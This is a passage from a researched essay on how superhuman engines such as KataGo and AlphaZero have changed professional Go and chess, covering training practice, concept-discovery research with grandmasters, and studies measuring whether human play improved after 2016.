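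Streaming has given chess players a new way to earn money, though a player's strength is only part of what attracts viewers. Stream Hatchet counted 12.7 million hours watched on Nakamura's channel in 2022, about as many as for the entire 2021 title match. The other two big channels it names, GothamChess and BotezLive, belong to strong players who are not grandmasters. Personalities seem to matter less at the top tournaments. Channels where streamers rebroadcast the games with their own commentary drew only 1.8% of the viewing of the 2024 Candidates, and Stream Hatchet takes such low shares as a sign that viewers came for the chess.

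By one measure, teaching has grown too. Play Magnus Group sold over 90% more video courses on its site Chessable in November 2021 than a year earlier. That may not mean more work for teachers, since a grandmaster can record a course once and sell it to thousands of people.

These figures suggest that people still spend time and money on human players. They are equally consistent with a growing profession and with a few stars taking nearly all the new income.

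### A handicap match as a new source of income

In July 2026 Shin played three games in Seoul against KataGo, the engine that most South Korean professionals train with. He lost the first and won the other two. An even match would have had little suspense, so Shin placed two stones on the board before KataGo's first move, which put him about 18 points ahead. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, KataGo was also limited to 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours a game.

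Shin was not the favourite against KataGo, even with a two-stone handicap. Morse told Lantz that professionals given the same handicap win only about one game in ten against FineArt. He also thought the organisers had turned down some of the settings that make KataGo aggressive in handicap games, which may have helped Shin.

Shin earned a luxury car and 250 million won (roughly $170,000), including game fees, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese report citing the Yonhap news agency. The cash was close to a fifth of his prize money for 2020. Morse had heard that the backers were wealthy Korean fans who wanted to hold such a match every year, raising the difficulty if the human kept winning. 권's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다* (2026), in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, presented the result as a fresh sign of human potential ten years after the "AlphaGo shock".

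A machine that nobody can beat on equal terms has become a reason to pay a human player. Only the world's best player is likely to benefit much, because the backers plan to invite whoever is ranked first.

### The evaluation bar

Before engines, most spectators had to ask a stronger player who was winning. Now many broadcasts show an evaluation bar, a strip beside the board that moves up and down with the engine's evaluation of the position. The official broadcast of the 2026 title match goes further, with estimates of each player's winning chances, a graph of the evaluation and a tool that predicts the next move, according to ChessBase's *World-сlass commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026). Unlike the players, viewers and commentators can therefore see a mistake the moment it happens.

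Viewers disagree about whether an evaluation bar improves a chess broadcast. In *The Great Eval Bar Debate*, a discussion on Lichess during the 2024 Candidates, one argued that people with jobs and families have no time to work out who is better in four games at once. Another missed the broadcasts on which the grandmasters Judit Polgar and Peter Leko explained the players' thinking without a bar. A third liked having both, finding it interesting to watch commentators work things out and useful to know when somebody has missed a win. These are the opinions of a few enthusiasts, and the viewing figures don't settle the argument. One viewer pointed out that the most popular broadcast had a bar, but so did the far less popular official one, and another attributed the difference in popularity to marketing.

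The bar can also make players look worse than they are. An evaluation of +2.5 may depend on moves that no human would find, so a viewer who sees the bar drop can't tell whether the player missed something simple or something almost impossible. Broadcasters probably still hire grandmasters partly because they can tell viewers which mistakes a strong human should have avoided. The 2026 broadcast has Leko, Peter Svidler and Maurice Ashley as commentators, although the engine evaluates every position better than they do.

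Professionals have also lost some of their awe of each other. Kim Chae-young, one of the best women Go players, told Michelle Kim that the top men used to seem invincible, but that she saw how often they make mistakes when she analysed their games with an engine.

*AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (2022) proposes that when a chess match is tied, an engine should decide the winner by judging who played better. To the objection that this would encourage people to play like computers, the paper replies that top players already learn everything they can from engines. That answers the concern about style, but spectators who came to watch two people compete would still have to accept a winner chosen by a machine, and their interest pays for the match.

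### Why Lee Sedol stopped and others went on

Lee Sedol submitted his resignation to the Korea Baduk Association (*baduk* is Korean for Go) on 19 November 2019. He was 36 and had won 18 international and 32 domestic titles, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol retirement reported worldwide* (2019). CNN (2019) reported that he told Yonhap that even if he became the best player again, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated", and that he thought his one win against AlphaGo was probably due to a bug. His last professional match was also against a program, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* (2024).

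His later interviews suggest that losing was not the only thing that bothered him. He told Michelle Kim that he had learned Go as an art and had inspired fans by finding new techniques, whereas players now copied moves "from an answer key". "My reason for playing Go has vanished," he said. People would still have paid to watch him perform, but he had thought of himself as someone who discovered things about the game. An engine could now do that better, and he missed that part of his work.

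AlphaGo alone does not explain Lee's retirement. He kept playing for more than three years after the match, and he was well above the median age of 27 in Choi and colleagues' data. His comments on AI have also varied. On Google's blog in 2024, he was "quite optimistic" about AI and thought people could make great progress with it. A few months later, he told the *New York Times* that losing had meant his "entire world was collapsing", according to The Decoder's summary of the interview.

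Shin was a teenager when Lee lost, and he built his career training with engines. He told Michelle Kim that AI stops him from becoming arrogant and "gives me a reason to keep improving". He believes that he can play Go that "tells a story that only a human can". He had hoped to win all three of his games against KataGo, and after the second he admitted that another defeat would have hit him hard.

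Leading chess players sound more like Shin. Carlsen has called AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess, his hero. Kasparov says that AI has not hurt chess and that people are still interested in human players. Kasparov lost his rematch with Deep Blue when Carlsen was six, so both had far longer than Lee to get used to machines that play better than people. They are also among the most successful players in history, so their contentment is weak evidence of the feelings of a grandmaster who scrapes by on lessons and small prizes.

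Since retiring, Lee has designed board games, taught at a university and given talks. At an education fair in Seoul, he warned students and parents that AI would affect their work too, and that "it may not be a happy ending". He has become more hopeful about Go, and told Michelle Kim that AI might yet help somebody play the masterpiece every professional dreams of.

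## How players train with engines, and what they understand of the engine's moves

Professional Go players now do much of their training alone with an engine. Shin Jin-seo opens KataGo every morning, and before a match he spends most of his waking hours on it. "It's almost like an ascetic practice," he told Michelle Kim of MIT Technology Review. KataGo shows him the best move in any position and how much worse the others are, but it doesn't explain why. Players have to work out the reasons themselves, and even the best players often can't.

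### A session with KataGo

A player might start a session from a game they lost or an opening they expect to face. KataGo marks its preferred move with a blue spot and gives each candidate move a win rate and an expected lead in points.

These numbers come from a neural network combined with a search. David Wu, who wrote KataGo, explains the method in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. The network suggests promising moves and estimates how likely each side is to win. The search plays those moves out, runs the network on the positions they lead to, and uses the results to correct the first estimates. So the win rate beside a blue spot combines estimates from many continuations, most of which the player never sees.

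Suppose it is Black's turn early in a game. In this invented example, Black has a win rate of 52% and leads by 0.2 points after playing the blue spot, but has a win rate of 42% and trails by 0.5 points after the move Black wanted to play. The player tries the weaker move and follows KataGo's best replies for about ten moves, then does the same from the blue spot. Perhaps White ends up attacking a group of Black's stones after the weaker move but not after the blue spot.

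A player can test a possible reason for an engine's choice by changing the position. Shin rearranges the stones on the screen to try to understand KataGo's choices. For example, a player might suspect that KataGo prefers one move to another because a group is weak. If the two moves become equally good once Black has an extra stone near that group, the weakness was probably the reason. If the gap between the moves stays the same, the explanation was wrong and the player has to look for another.

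This is slow and doesn't always produce an answer. Kim Chae-young, who showed Michelle Kim her screen during a session, said of KataGo that "it seems like it's thinking in a higher dimension". She learns from it more by developing "a gut feeling" than by reasoning through each move. Morse told Lantz that many professionals also play practice games against KataGo.

Players memorise much of what they take from these sessions. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025), an essay by a competitive Go player, explains that the corners barely affect each other early in the game, so players learn joseki (standard corner sequences) for each corner separately and combine them. In one of the essayist's practice games, the whole-board position after seven moves did not appear in a database of 80,000 games. Yet up to move 36, both players made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board.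 The essayist expects to make only five to ten real decisions in the first 60 moves of a tournament game.

### Why points are easier to learn from than win rates

Leela Zero and similar engines gave players a win rate but no estimate of the score. A win rate shows who is likely to win, but it is a poor measure of how bad a mistake was.

The essayist shows this with komi, the points White receives for moving second. On an empty board, the essayist's engine gives White a 60% win rate with a komi of 7.5 points and 44% with 6.5. One point is therefore worth 16 percentage points at the start of the game, and an early mistake that loses one point will often lower a player's win rate by 10 to 20 percentage points. Later, the same mistake may barely change the win rate because one side is already winning comfortably. A player whose win rate has fallen to 10% can't lose another 15 percentage points.

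A student who picked out their worst mistakes by win rate would study small slips in the opening and overlook large blunders in games that were already lost. Measuring mistakes in points makes them much easier to compare across stages of the game.

Engines trained only to win have another fault as teachers. A win by half a point counts as much in their training as a win by 50, so an engine that is far ahead may give points away, and a student could mistake the wasteful move for a good one. When the engine is far behind, every move has a win rate close to zero, so the ranking of moves means very little. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* says KataGo avoids this by treating the score as a secondary goal, which makes it much better at handicap games. The post also says players like to analyse games with KataGo because it estimates the score and "ownership", meaning which player is likely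 to end up with each point on the board.

KataGo's developer originally added these estimates to help the engine learn. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced KataGo, explains that a game's result is a noisy, yes-or-no signal. A network that learns only that Black lost has no indication of where Black went wrong. But the result depends on the score, which depends on who owns each of the board's 361 points. Training the network to also predict the score and the owner of each point made learning noticeably more efficient.

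Human players benefit for much the same reason. If a mistake loses eight points and the ownership map changes mainly in the lower left corner, the player knows where to look. The player couldn't tell this from a drop in win rate from 55% to 20%. The point loss and the map don't explain why the move was a mistake, but they leave far fewer explanations to consider.

An engine's estimate of the lead in points can also mislead. In one example from the forum thread *Score mean versus probability*, a player wins by 50 points if they can capture a large group and loses by 2 if they can't. If the capture works one time in ten, the average result is a lead of 3.2 points (0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 2), though the player has only a 10% chance of winning. A player who looks at both numbers can tell that something in the position is unsettled.

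### Preparing a chess opening

Chess players have worked with engines for longer and use them mainly to prepare openings. People have mostly drawn on engines' knowledge by having them evaluate particular positions or moves, according to *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose a player has White against an opponent who usually answers 1.e4 with the Sicilian Defence, 1...c5. She looks up his past games in a database to see which variation he prefers, then runs an engine on the positions where she could try something new. She has it display several moves, because her opponent has probably studied the engine's first choice. A move that is a fifth of a pawn worse may serve her better if Black has only one good reply and it is hard to find, which the engine's ranking does not take into account. As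 Schut and colleagues point out, AlphaZero learned to play optimally, whereas people can also exploit an opponent's limited strength, time or energy.

She saves the results in a file that branches like a tree. She needs only one move for each of her own turns, but she needs an answer to every reasonable reply by Black. If Black has three plausible replies at each turn, five turns produce 3⁵, or 243, lines. Some of these lead to the same positions and she can leave out others, but the file can still grow much faster than she can memorize it.

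Next she has to memorise the file, usually by replaying the lines with her own moves hidden and trying to recall them. If the opponent walks into her preparation, she can play fifteen or twenty moves in a few minutes while he uses up his time working out replies.

Sooner or later a player's opponent makes a move that isn't in her preparation file, or the file ends. The engine might have evaluated the position at +0.8, but she now has to find the moves that preserve that advantage. If she remembers only the moves in the file, she may not know whether she was supposed to attack the king or exchange pieces. Her preparation is much more useful if she worked out the plan at home, when she could still try the alternatives and see what was wrong with them.

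According to the essay on Go, the whole position matters to the next move in chess, so players memorise whole positions and can tell when they have left their preparation. A Go player, however, can still be playing from memory in every corner when the position on the whole board is one nobody has ever seen.

### Study groups, teachers and old intuitions

SheepNav's *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* reproduces the opening of Michelle Kim's feature, which begins at the Korea Baduk Association's building in Seoul and mentions rooms "once filled with the soft clatter of hands". This suggests that professionals study together less than they used to, but a journalist's description of one building can't show how many study groups closed or whether the pandemic moved some online.

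A study group could judge a position better than most of its members could alone. An engine gives a more reliable judgement in seconds, so players have mostly lost that reason to meet. But players in a group also had to defend their moves to people who disagreed, which they don't have to do when they study with an engine such as KataGo.

Häggström describes many chess players as having replaced the review after a game with a look at the engine. Opponents who went over a game together could learn what the other had feared and which moves the other had never considered, which an engine's evaluation doesn't show. A player who loses to the same person every year may need that information more than the best move.

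Teachers lost some of their authority because pupils can now check what they say with an engine. Kim Chae-young learned Go from her father, also a professional, and for decades the usual way to become strong was to study under top players. A pupil who doubted a teacher's verdict on an opening had to find someone stronger to ask. Now a pupil with a laptop can find out that a teacher's favourite move loses two points. Good teachers can still pick out a mistake the pupil is ready to understand and explain it in words, so pupils probably still rely on them more for explanations than for verdicts on moves.

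Players also had to give up some of their own judgement. For centuries professionals had relied on principles to cope with the game's complexity. One was that invading a corner early gave up more than it gained. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned from the rules alone, without any human games. After three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The principles were evidently not needed to play well, and engines showed that some were wrong. Park Jeong-sang, the commentator, says that players have completely stopped using some moves that were once common sense.

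For Kim Chae-young this meant starting again. "I needed time to abandon everything I had learned before," she told Michelle Kim. "The intuition I had built up over the years turned out to be wrong." "Everything" is probably too strong, because engines changed openings most. In the middle of the game, where there are too many possibilities to memorise, professionals still rely on their own judgement, and the ability to calculate a long fight in one's head remained useful after 2016. But intuition is hard to correct selectively, because a player usually can't say which past games a feeling about a position came from. Relearning presumably took more effort the longer a player had spent on the old principles.

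### Learning from a verdict without reasons

The exact position on the screen will almost never occur again. To learn anything beyond a memorised sequence, the player has to guess which features of the position made the engine's move good.

Suppose KataGo recommends invading a corner. Early invasions may be good in general, or this one may work only because the opponent's nearby stones are badly placed to profit from it. It may also depend on a ladder, a zigzag chase whose outcome is decided by stones on the far side of the board. Each explanation fits the recommendation, but they would lead the player to different choices in the next game. A strong human teacher could say which was right, whereas a player using an engine has to try several similar positions and may stop at the first explanation that sounds good.

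Sometimes the engine's top choice is barely better than the alternatives, and there is nothing to explain. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* says that in the opening, both engines and people usually regard more than ten moves as about equally good. The display still marks one of them with a blue spot, and a player who assumes that it is the only correct move may invent a principle to account for a difference of a tenth of a point.

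How much a player learns probably also depends on when they look at the engine. Someone reviewing their own game has already chosen their moves and usually remembers why. When KataGo shows that one of those moves lost six points, it reveals a specific mistake in the player's thinking, perhaps a reply they missed or one whose result they misjudged. They can then hide the engine's suggestion, look for a better move, and compare the two.

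Clicking through the engine's line is much easier, and each move looks sensible once it appears. This gives the player practice in recognising good moves, but in a game they will have to find them without help, much as a student who can follow every step of a proof may be unable to write one. A player who knows that the engine is almost always right will find its moves convincing anyway, so feeling that they understand a move is a poor guide to whether they do. The competitive player who wrote the essay admits to "fighting against the temptation to stop thinking" whenever the engine is running. Students who consult an engine during a game give in to that temptation before trying to find a move themselves.

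No study seems to have compared the two methods directly, so the case for reviewing one's own games rests mainly on this reasoning. The essayist knows players who have clearly improved by using AI, but is still trying to work out how they differ from those who haven't.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, investigated whether an engine contains ideas that people lack but could learn. They used AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess without studying human games. Its network turns each position into long lists of numbers, one for each layer. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in one of these lists, represented by a vector v. Multiplying the list by v would then measure how strongly a position shows the concept.

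To find candidates, they took positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, which gives the weaker one an expected score of 39%, so an idea that separated them was probably one that AlphaZero had learned late in its training. For each position they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered. They then looked for the simplest vector that gave the preferred continuation a higher value at every step:

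minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of numbers for the position t moves into the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the list for the same point in a worse one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small sets most of those entries to zero. A vector of all zeros would also meet the condition, so a usable version has to exclude it. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

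This produced many vectors. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove those that represented familiar ideas or applied to only a single position.

In the first stage, the researchers tested whether they could teach a concept to another program. They picked positions that illustrated the concept and used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student, one that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. They also trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to show how much any good chess training would have helped. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

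The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and extracted the main patterns in the numbers it produced for each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reproduced its vector more accurately than the human patterns did, regardless of how many patterns were used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

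"Novel" here means only that the idea was harder to reconstruct from grandmasters' games, as AlphaZero's network represents them. A grandmaster might have understood the idea well but never had occasion to play it.

The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or a description for any concept, so they had to work out from the moves alone what the puzzles had in common.

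| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, though the fourth got only one more puzzle right. Results got better for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

The evidence of improvement, which comes from four people, looks much weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, about one-seventh of the gain. But gains on eight concepts, losses on two and a total of 11 extra puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3, calculated across the 13 concepts in the usual way. The gain is then less than three times its standard error, which is still evidence of improvement.

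It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may only have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves, although they think this is less likely with players this strong, who look for such moves anyway. A comparison group that studied random AlphaZero positions, as some of the student programs did, would have helped to settle this. The "correct" answer was whatever AlphaZero played, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, not success against opponents.

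In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster playing White moved a bishop to e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved it to g5 instead, and retreated to e3 only after Black attacked it with a pawn. This leaves Black's pawn on h6, where the king is more exposed, though the detour seems to waste a move. A few moves later White gives up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. White then has the better position, but would be losing if Black's pawn were not on h6.

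A strong player who sees the continuation can explain that move, but the idea linking it to the other puzzles in the group is much harder to describe. Schut and colleagues admit that what the examples have in common is not immediately clear, yet the grandmaster who studied them went from none of four correct to two of four. If that improvement was real, the grandmaster learned something from AlphaZero that the researchers could not put into words. Kim Chae-young's "gut feeling" may be the same kind of knowledge.

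The grandmasters had to give their own answer before they saw AlphaZero's, and reviewing one's own games is useful for the same reason. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero, so that they could learn from its replies why it had rejected those moves. Go professionals already do this with KataGo.

### Whether there are general principles to find

Engines' networks contain many ideas that people have names for. McGrath and colleagues could predict many human chess concepts from the numbers inside AlphaZero's network, though it was trained without human games (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022).

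Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, collected 10,000 Go games with move-by-move comments by people. They trained linear probes, which are simple statistical models, on the numbers Go networks compute for each position. The probes predicted which terms the commentator would use, such as "ladder" or "sente" (a move the opponent has to answer, which lets the player keep the initiative). Simple patterns of stones showed up in the networks' early layers, while the ideas behind players' vocabulary were easiest to extract from the later ones.

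A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that it uses the information to choose a move. Probes of this kind can detect something like the human idea of sente, but not concepts that researchers don't already know to look for. Tomlin told Michelle Kim that the concepts Go players have picked up from AI so far are "probably only a small portion of what you could potentially learn".

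Nam Chi-hyung, a Go professor at Myongji University, thinks even the best players have not worked out the general principles behind engines' moves. She says they can imitate the moves but have not found a new way of understanding the game, because they cannot see the engine's reasoning. This fits what Kim Chae-young says about her own training.

Perhaps few such principles exist. In *Article*, a forum thread started by Matovic (2026), the chess programming enthusiast Graham Laight suggests in reply to Nam that today's networks find many surface patterns but miss the deeper ones. If he is right, an engine might play superbly without relying on anything short enough to teach. The AlphaZero study gives some reason to doubt this, since the surviving concepts carried over to positions that the student programs had not seen. But a concept that helps in a few dozen similar positions is much narrower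 than a general principle.

Players may also have learned something general from engines that they can't put into words. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) reports that professionals since 2016 have tended to leave more fights unresolved at once, as engines do. But the trend began after 2008, well before AlphaGo.

Language models might supply the missing reasons, and researchers have built one, LoGos, that recommends Go moves and writes an analysis of them. So far its explanations are less reliable than its moves. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), which tests a version of LoGos on Go terms, cites earlier findings that such models can choose a suitable move and then explain it inaccurately or misuse Go vocabulary. A wrong explanation of a good move could harm a learner more than no explanation, because the move's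 success would seem to confirm it.

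## Whether human play has improved

Professional Go players have trained with engines for about nine years, but their ratings can't show whether they have improved, because nobody's rating changes if everyone improves by the same amount. Researchers have therefore used engines to score players' moves, including moves from games older than any engine. They found that professionals play the opening better than they did before 2016. It is less clear whether players now understand the game better or have just memorised better openings, and their middle-game play shows little sign of improvement.

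### Scoring a move against the engine's best

The largest study is by the marketing researcher Minkyu Shin and three co-authors. (Shin Jin-seo, the player, appears later in this section under his full name first.) Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, give every move a score called the decision quality index. KataGo looks at the position the player faced and picks its own best move. It then estimates the player's win rate after that move and after the one the player really made:

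index = 100 − (win rate after the engine's move − win rate after the player's move)

Suppose KataGo's move would give Black a 55% win rate and Black's actual move gives 52.5%. The move loses 2.5 percentage points, so its index is 97.5. A move that matches KataGo's choice scores 100.

The index measures how closely a player's moves agree with KataGo's evaluations. This is a sensible standard because KataGo is much stronger than the player, but its win rates assume engine-like play for the rest of the game. A move that makes the position easier for a human to handle could lower the index and still help the player win.

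An earlier paper, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), gives some evidence that the measure tracks game results. It used nearly the same measure, without subtracting the loss from 100. Over roughly the first 150 moves of a game, winners lost an average of 3.43 percentage points per move and losers 3.88. Each player makes about 75 of those moves, so the difference adds up to about 34 percentage points.

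### Sixty-six flat years and a rise

Shin and colleagues scored more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations for each decision, 58 billion in all. The researchers then compared the years, allowing for differences between players.

The quality of Go play hardly changed from 1950 to 2016, which surprised researchers. It rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong public engines in 2017. For most moves, the average quality index was about 0.6 higher than before.

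Changes in the rules may explain some of the flatness. Morse told Lantz that komi has risen from about 3.5 points to about 7.5. If KataGo scored old games with the komi of their day, Black began well ahead, and a mistake lowers the win rate less when one side is already winning. Mistakes from the 1950s would then look smaller than they were, which would hide some progress. If KataGo used modern komi, it evaluated those players' moves under a rule they weren't playing by. Neither problem would produce a sudden rise after 2016.

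Choi and colleagues found a similar break using different games and another engine, Leela Zero. They analyzed 750,990 moves, the first 30 from each of 25,033 games played from 2015 to 2019. Before February 2017, professionals lost an average of 2.47 percentage points of win probability per move compared with Leela Zero's best choice. Afterwards, they lost 0.756 points less, a reduction of just over 30%.

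Players also made fewer bad mistakes. Choi and colleagues counted an error whenever a player's win rate fell by at least 10 percentage points from one of their moves to the next. Errors per game fell by 0.15 to 0.5, depending on the estimate, and the worst mistake in a game became 4 to 7 percentage points smaller.

Players seem to have improved gradually, with no great jump when the first strong public engine came out. When Choi and colleagues allowed for a trend, they found that move quality had been rising by only 0.007 points per quarter before the engine's release, and by a further 0.116 per quarter afterwards. A steady climb at that combined rate over the eleven quarters to the end of 2019 would average about 0.74 points, close to the 0.756 they reported for the whole period.

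Something other than engines could have improved professional play in those years, so Choi and colleagues compared China and South Korea with Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was much lower. Chinese and South Korean players improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than Japanese players. That is less than half the full gain, but Japanese players could use engines too, so the comparison probably understates the effect.

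These gains are small when converted to territory. In the opening, one point of territory can shift the win rate by 16 percentage points, according to the komi comparison in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*. A player makes 15 of the first 30 moves, so saving 0.756 percentage points on each adds up to about 11 percentage points, or roughly 0.7 points of territory. The conversion is crude because the 16 comes from one person's home engine and an empty board. Still, half a point can decide a professional game, so a gain of 0.7 points is useful.

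### Engines that players could question

Professional Go players' moves improved very little at first after AlphaGo's victory. Shin, Kim and Kim scored 1.3 million moves by South Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. The average loss in the first 50 moves barely changed between AlphaGo's match in March 2016 and October 2017, even though DeepMind had published 50 games that AlphaGo played against itself. It fell markedly once Leela Zero came out that October, followed by tools for exploring its analysis.

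Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that players learn from an engine's reasoning, not just its moves. By "reasoning" they mean the candidate moves, the win rate of each, and the continuations the engine predicts. With an engine, a player could try a different move and see how it would respond, which was impossible with a published game.

But the timing would look much the same if players had simply memorised more. Fifty games contain only a few examples of any one opening, whereas an engine gives the answer to any variation a player enters.

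Better evidence that engines caused the improvement comes from military service. South Korean men have to serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. While serving, players can enter at most one tournament a month, and few have the time or the hardware to study with an engine. Shin, Kim and Kim compared players who were in the military when engines became available with players who weren't. The servicemen's moves did not improve. Between AlphaGo's match and October 2017, the others gained 0.076 percentage points per move relative to the servicemen, which is well within the margin of error. After October 2017, the relative gain was 0.278 points.

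Military service had no significant effect on the moves of players who served in 2015, before there was anything to learn from engines. This rules out fairly well the possibility that service itself makes people worse at Go. It can't separate the effect of missing the engines from the effect of missing other changes in professional Go, such as the new openings their colleagues had begun to play. A serviceman who never used an engine would also have fallen behind if his rivals were all copying each other.

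### Could players have memorised it all?

If players had only memorized engine moves, their opening scores would rise without any improvement in their judgement. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways and concluded that memorization can't account for the whole gain. Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, the competitive player who wrote *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, finds none of the tests convincing.

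The main disagreement is about what counts as a new position. Shin and colleagues found that more than half of games had departed from every earlier sequence of moves in their database before move 10, and 99% had by move 21. They reasoned that nobody could have memorised the best move in a position nobody had seen, so if scores rose after move 20, players must have been making better decisions. Scores rose for moves 21 to 50.

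Vazquez Nuñez objects that Go players memorise joseki corner by corner, not whole boards. If each of the four corners had ten common patterns, they could combine in 10,000 ways, even before counting different move orders. A board can therefore easily be new even when every corner is familiar. This description of the game seems right to me, and it greatly weakens the test.

The second test left out the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The remaining moves had improved too, and Shin and colleagues argue that players can't have memorised moves the engine didn't recommend. But engines rate many opening moves as nearly equal, and Vazquez Nuñez says strong players know many of these as well as the first choice. Players may also have learned from Leela Zero or another engine whose first choice differed slightly from KataGo's. In either case, a memorised move would stay in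 the sample and score well.

A third test examined players' moves just after an opponent first departed from KataGo's choices. These replies had also improved. The same objection applies, because an opponent who plays KataGo's third choice has probably not left the openings that both players studied.

The other two tests concern novelty. Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that made its sequence new and subtracted the move's number from 60, so a game that became new at move 12 scores 48. These scores rose after 2016, so players were leaving recorded sequences earlier, even as many professionals complained that everyone's openings had become alike. The rise remained when the researchers counted only new moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also remained when they added 600,000 engine moves to the database, dated just before AlphaGo's victory, so that moves players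 had copied from those games would not count as new.

New combinations of familiar corners could explain both results. The added engine moves would fill only 10,000 games of 60 moves each, compared with about 98,000 human games, and could cover only a small part of the possible combinations.

Novelty also explains less of the improvement than the paper's title implies. Before strong engines, the move that made a game new scored 0.61 lower than other moves on average, and afterwards it scored only 0.09 lower. But each game has only one such move, so if it improved by 1.11 and the other 59 by 0.60, it accounts for about 3% of the total gain. New moves might have helped indirectly, by leading to positions that players handled better, but the paper doesn't show this.

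Opening quality still rose despite the objection, and the evidence that access to engines caused the rise still holds. However, the objection invalidates most of the tests meant to rule out memorisation, because they check for memorised whole-board positions and would miss the corner patterns that Go players memorise.

Players may still understand something about their new openings. Morse says professionals learned from engines that they can break off almost any joseki early if something elsewhere on the board matters more. He thinks top players now rely less on long sequences and more on principles for choosing between them. A player who picks the memorised pattern that suits the rest of the board has used some judgement, but the index can't show how much.

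### The missing improvement after move 50

Vazquez Nuñez's other objection, that the 2023 study stopped at move 60, is harder to answer. The study stopped there because earlier work had found that players' learning was concentrated before that move. In the graph that Shin, Kim and Kim published, average losses fell after the engines became public, but only for moves 1 to 50. For moves 51 to 140, the curves from before and after overlap.

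A game that neither player resigns lasts about 240 moves, and Vazquez Nuñez considers few of the first 60 to be real decisions. On this view, professionals have improved in the part of the game where they think least, by copying the engine's patterns, but they don't understand those patterns well enough to play better in the rest of the game.

Choi and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They found that younger players gained more than older ones, by 0.209 percentage points per move over the first 30 moves but only 0.053 over the first 180. These averages imply a difference of only about 0.02 over moves 31 to 180.

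However, measuring mistakes by lost win rate may hide some improvement in the middle game. If both players now make fewer mistakes in the opening, more games should still be close at move 50, and losing a point lowers a player's win rate more in a close game. Players could therefore lose fewer points in the middle game while their average loss of win rate stayed the same.

Scoring the moves in points would largely avoid this problem, but all three studies used win rates. Until somebody repeats the analysis in points, the overlapping curves are good evidence against a large improvement in the middle game but only weak evidence against a small one.

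Morse's opinion of past champions is consistent with a modest improvement in human play. He considers Shin Jin-seo by far the strongest human player in history, but he thinks past greats such as Go Seigen and Honinbo Shusaku could nearly match the rest of today's top 50 even without having studied with engines.

### Why chess is harder to measure

Analysts can score chess moves by measuring how far each one lowers an engine's evaluation, in fractions of a pawn, and then compare the average loss per move across decades. Preparation makes this comparison hard to interpret.

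Suppose a hypothetical player from the 1980s lost an average of 0.10 pawns per move over a 40-move game. A modern player who plays 15 memorised, engine-checked moves loses nothing on them. If the modern player's other 25 moves are exactly as good as the older player's, the average loss still falls to 0.0625 pawns, a drop of more than a third. Counting only from the first position that no database contains would exclude some memorised moves, but it would still treat a player's private preparation as if they had thought of it at the board.

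Some measures also discard useful information. Shin, Kim and Kim give the example of Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), who scored chess players by the share of their moves that were optimal. This measure treats a move a hundredth of a pawn worse than the engine's choice the same as one that loses the queen.

Changes in style also affect average losses. A player who exchanges pieces early often reaches positions where most sensible moves keep the balance, and so loses less per move than an equally strong player who attacks. Shorter time limits raise the average. Chess also has no clear dividing date like October 2017 in Go, because strong engines reached players over several years, alongside large databases of games. Even a clear fall in average losses would therefore be hard to attribute to engines alone.

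### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

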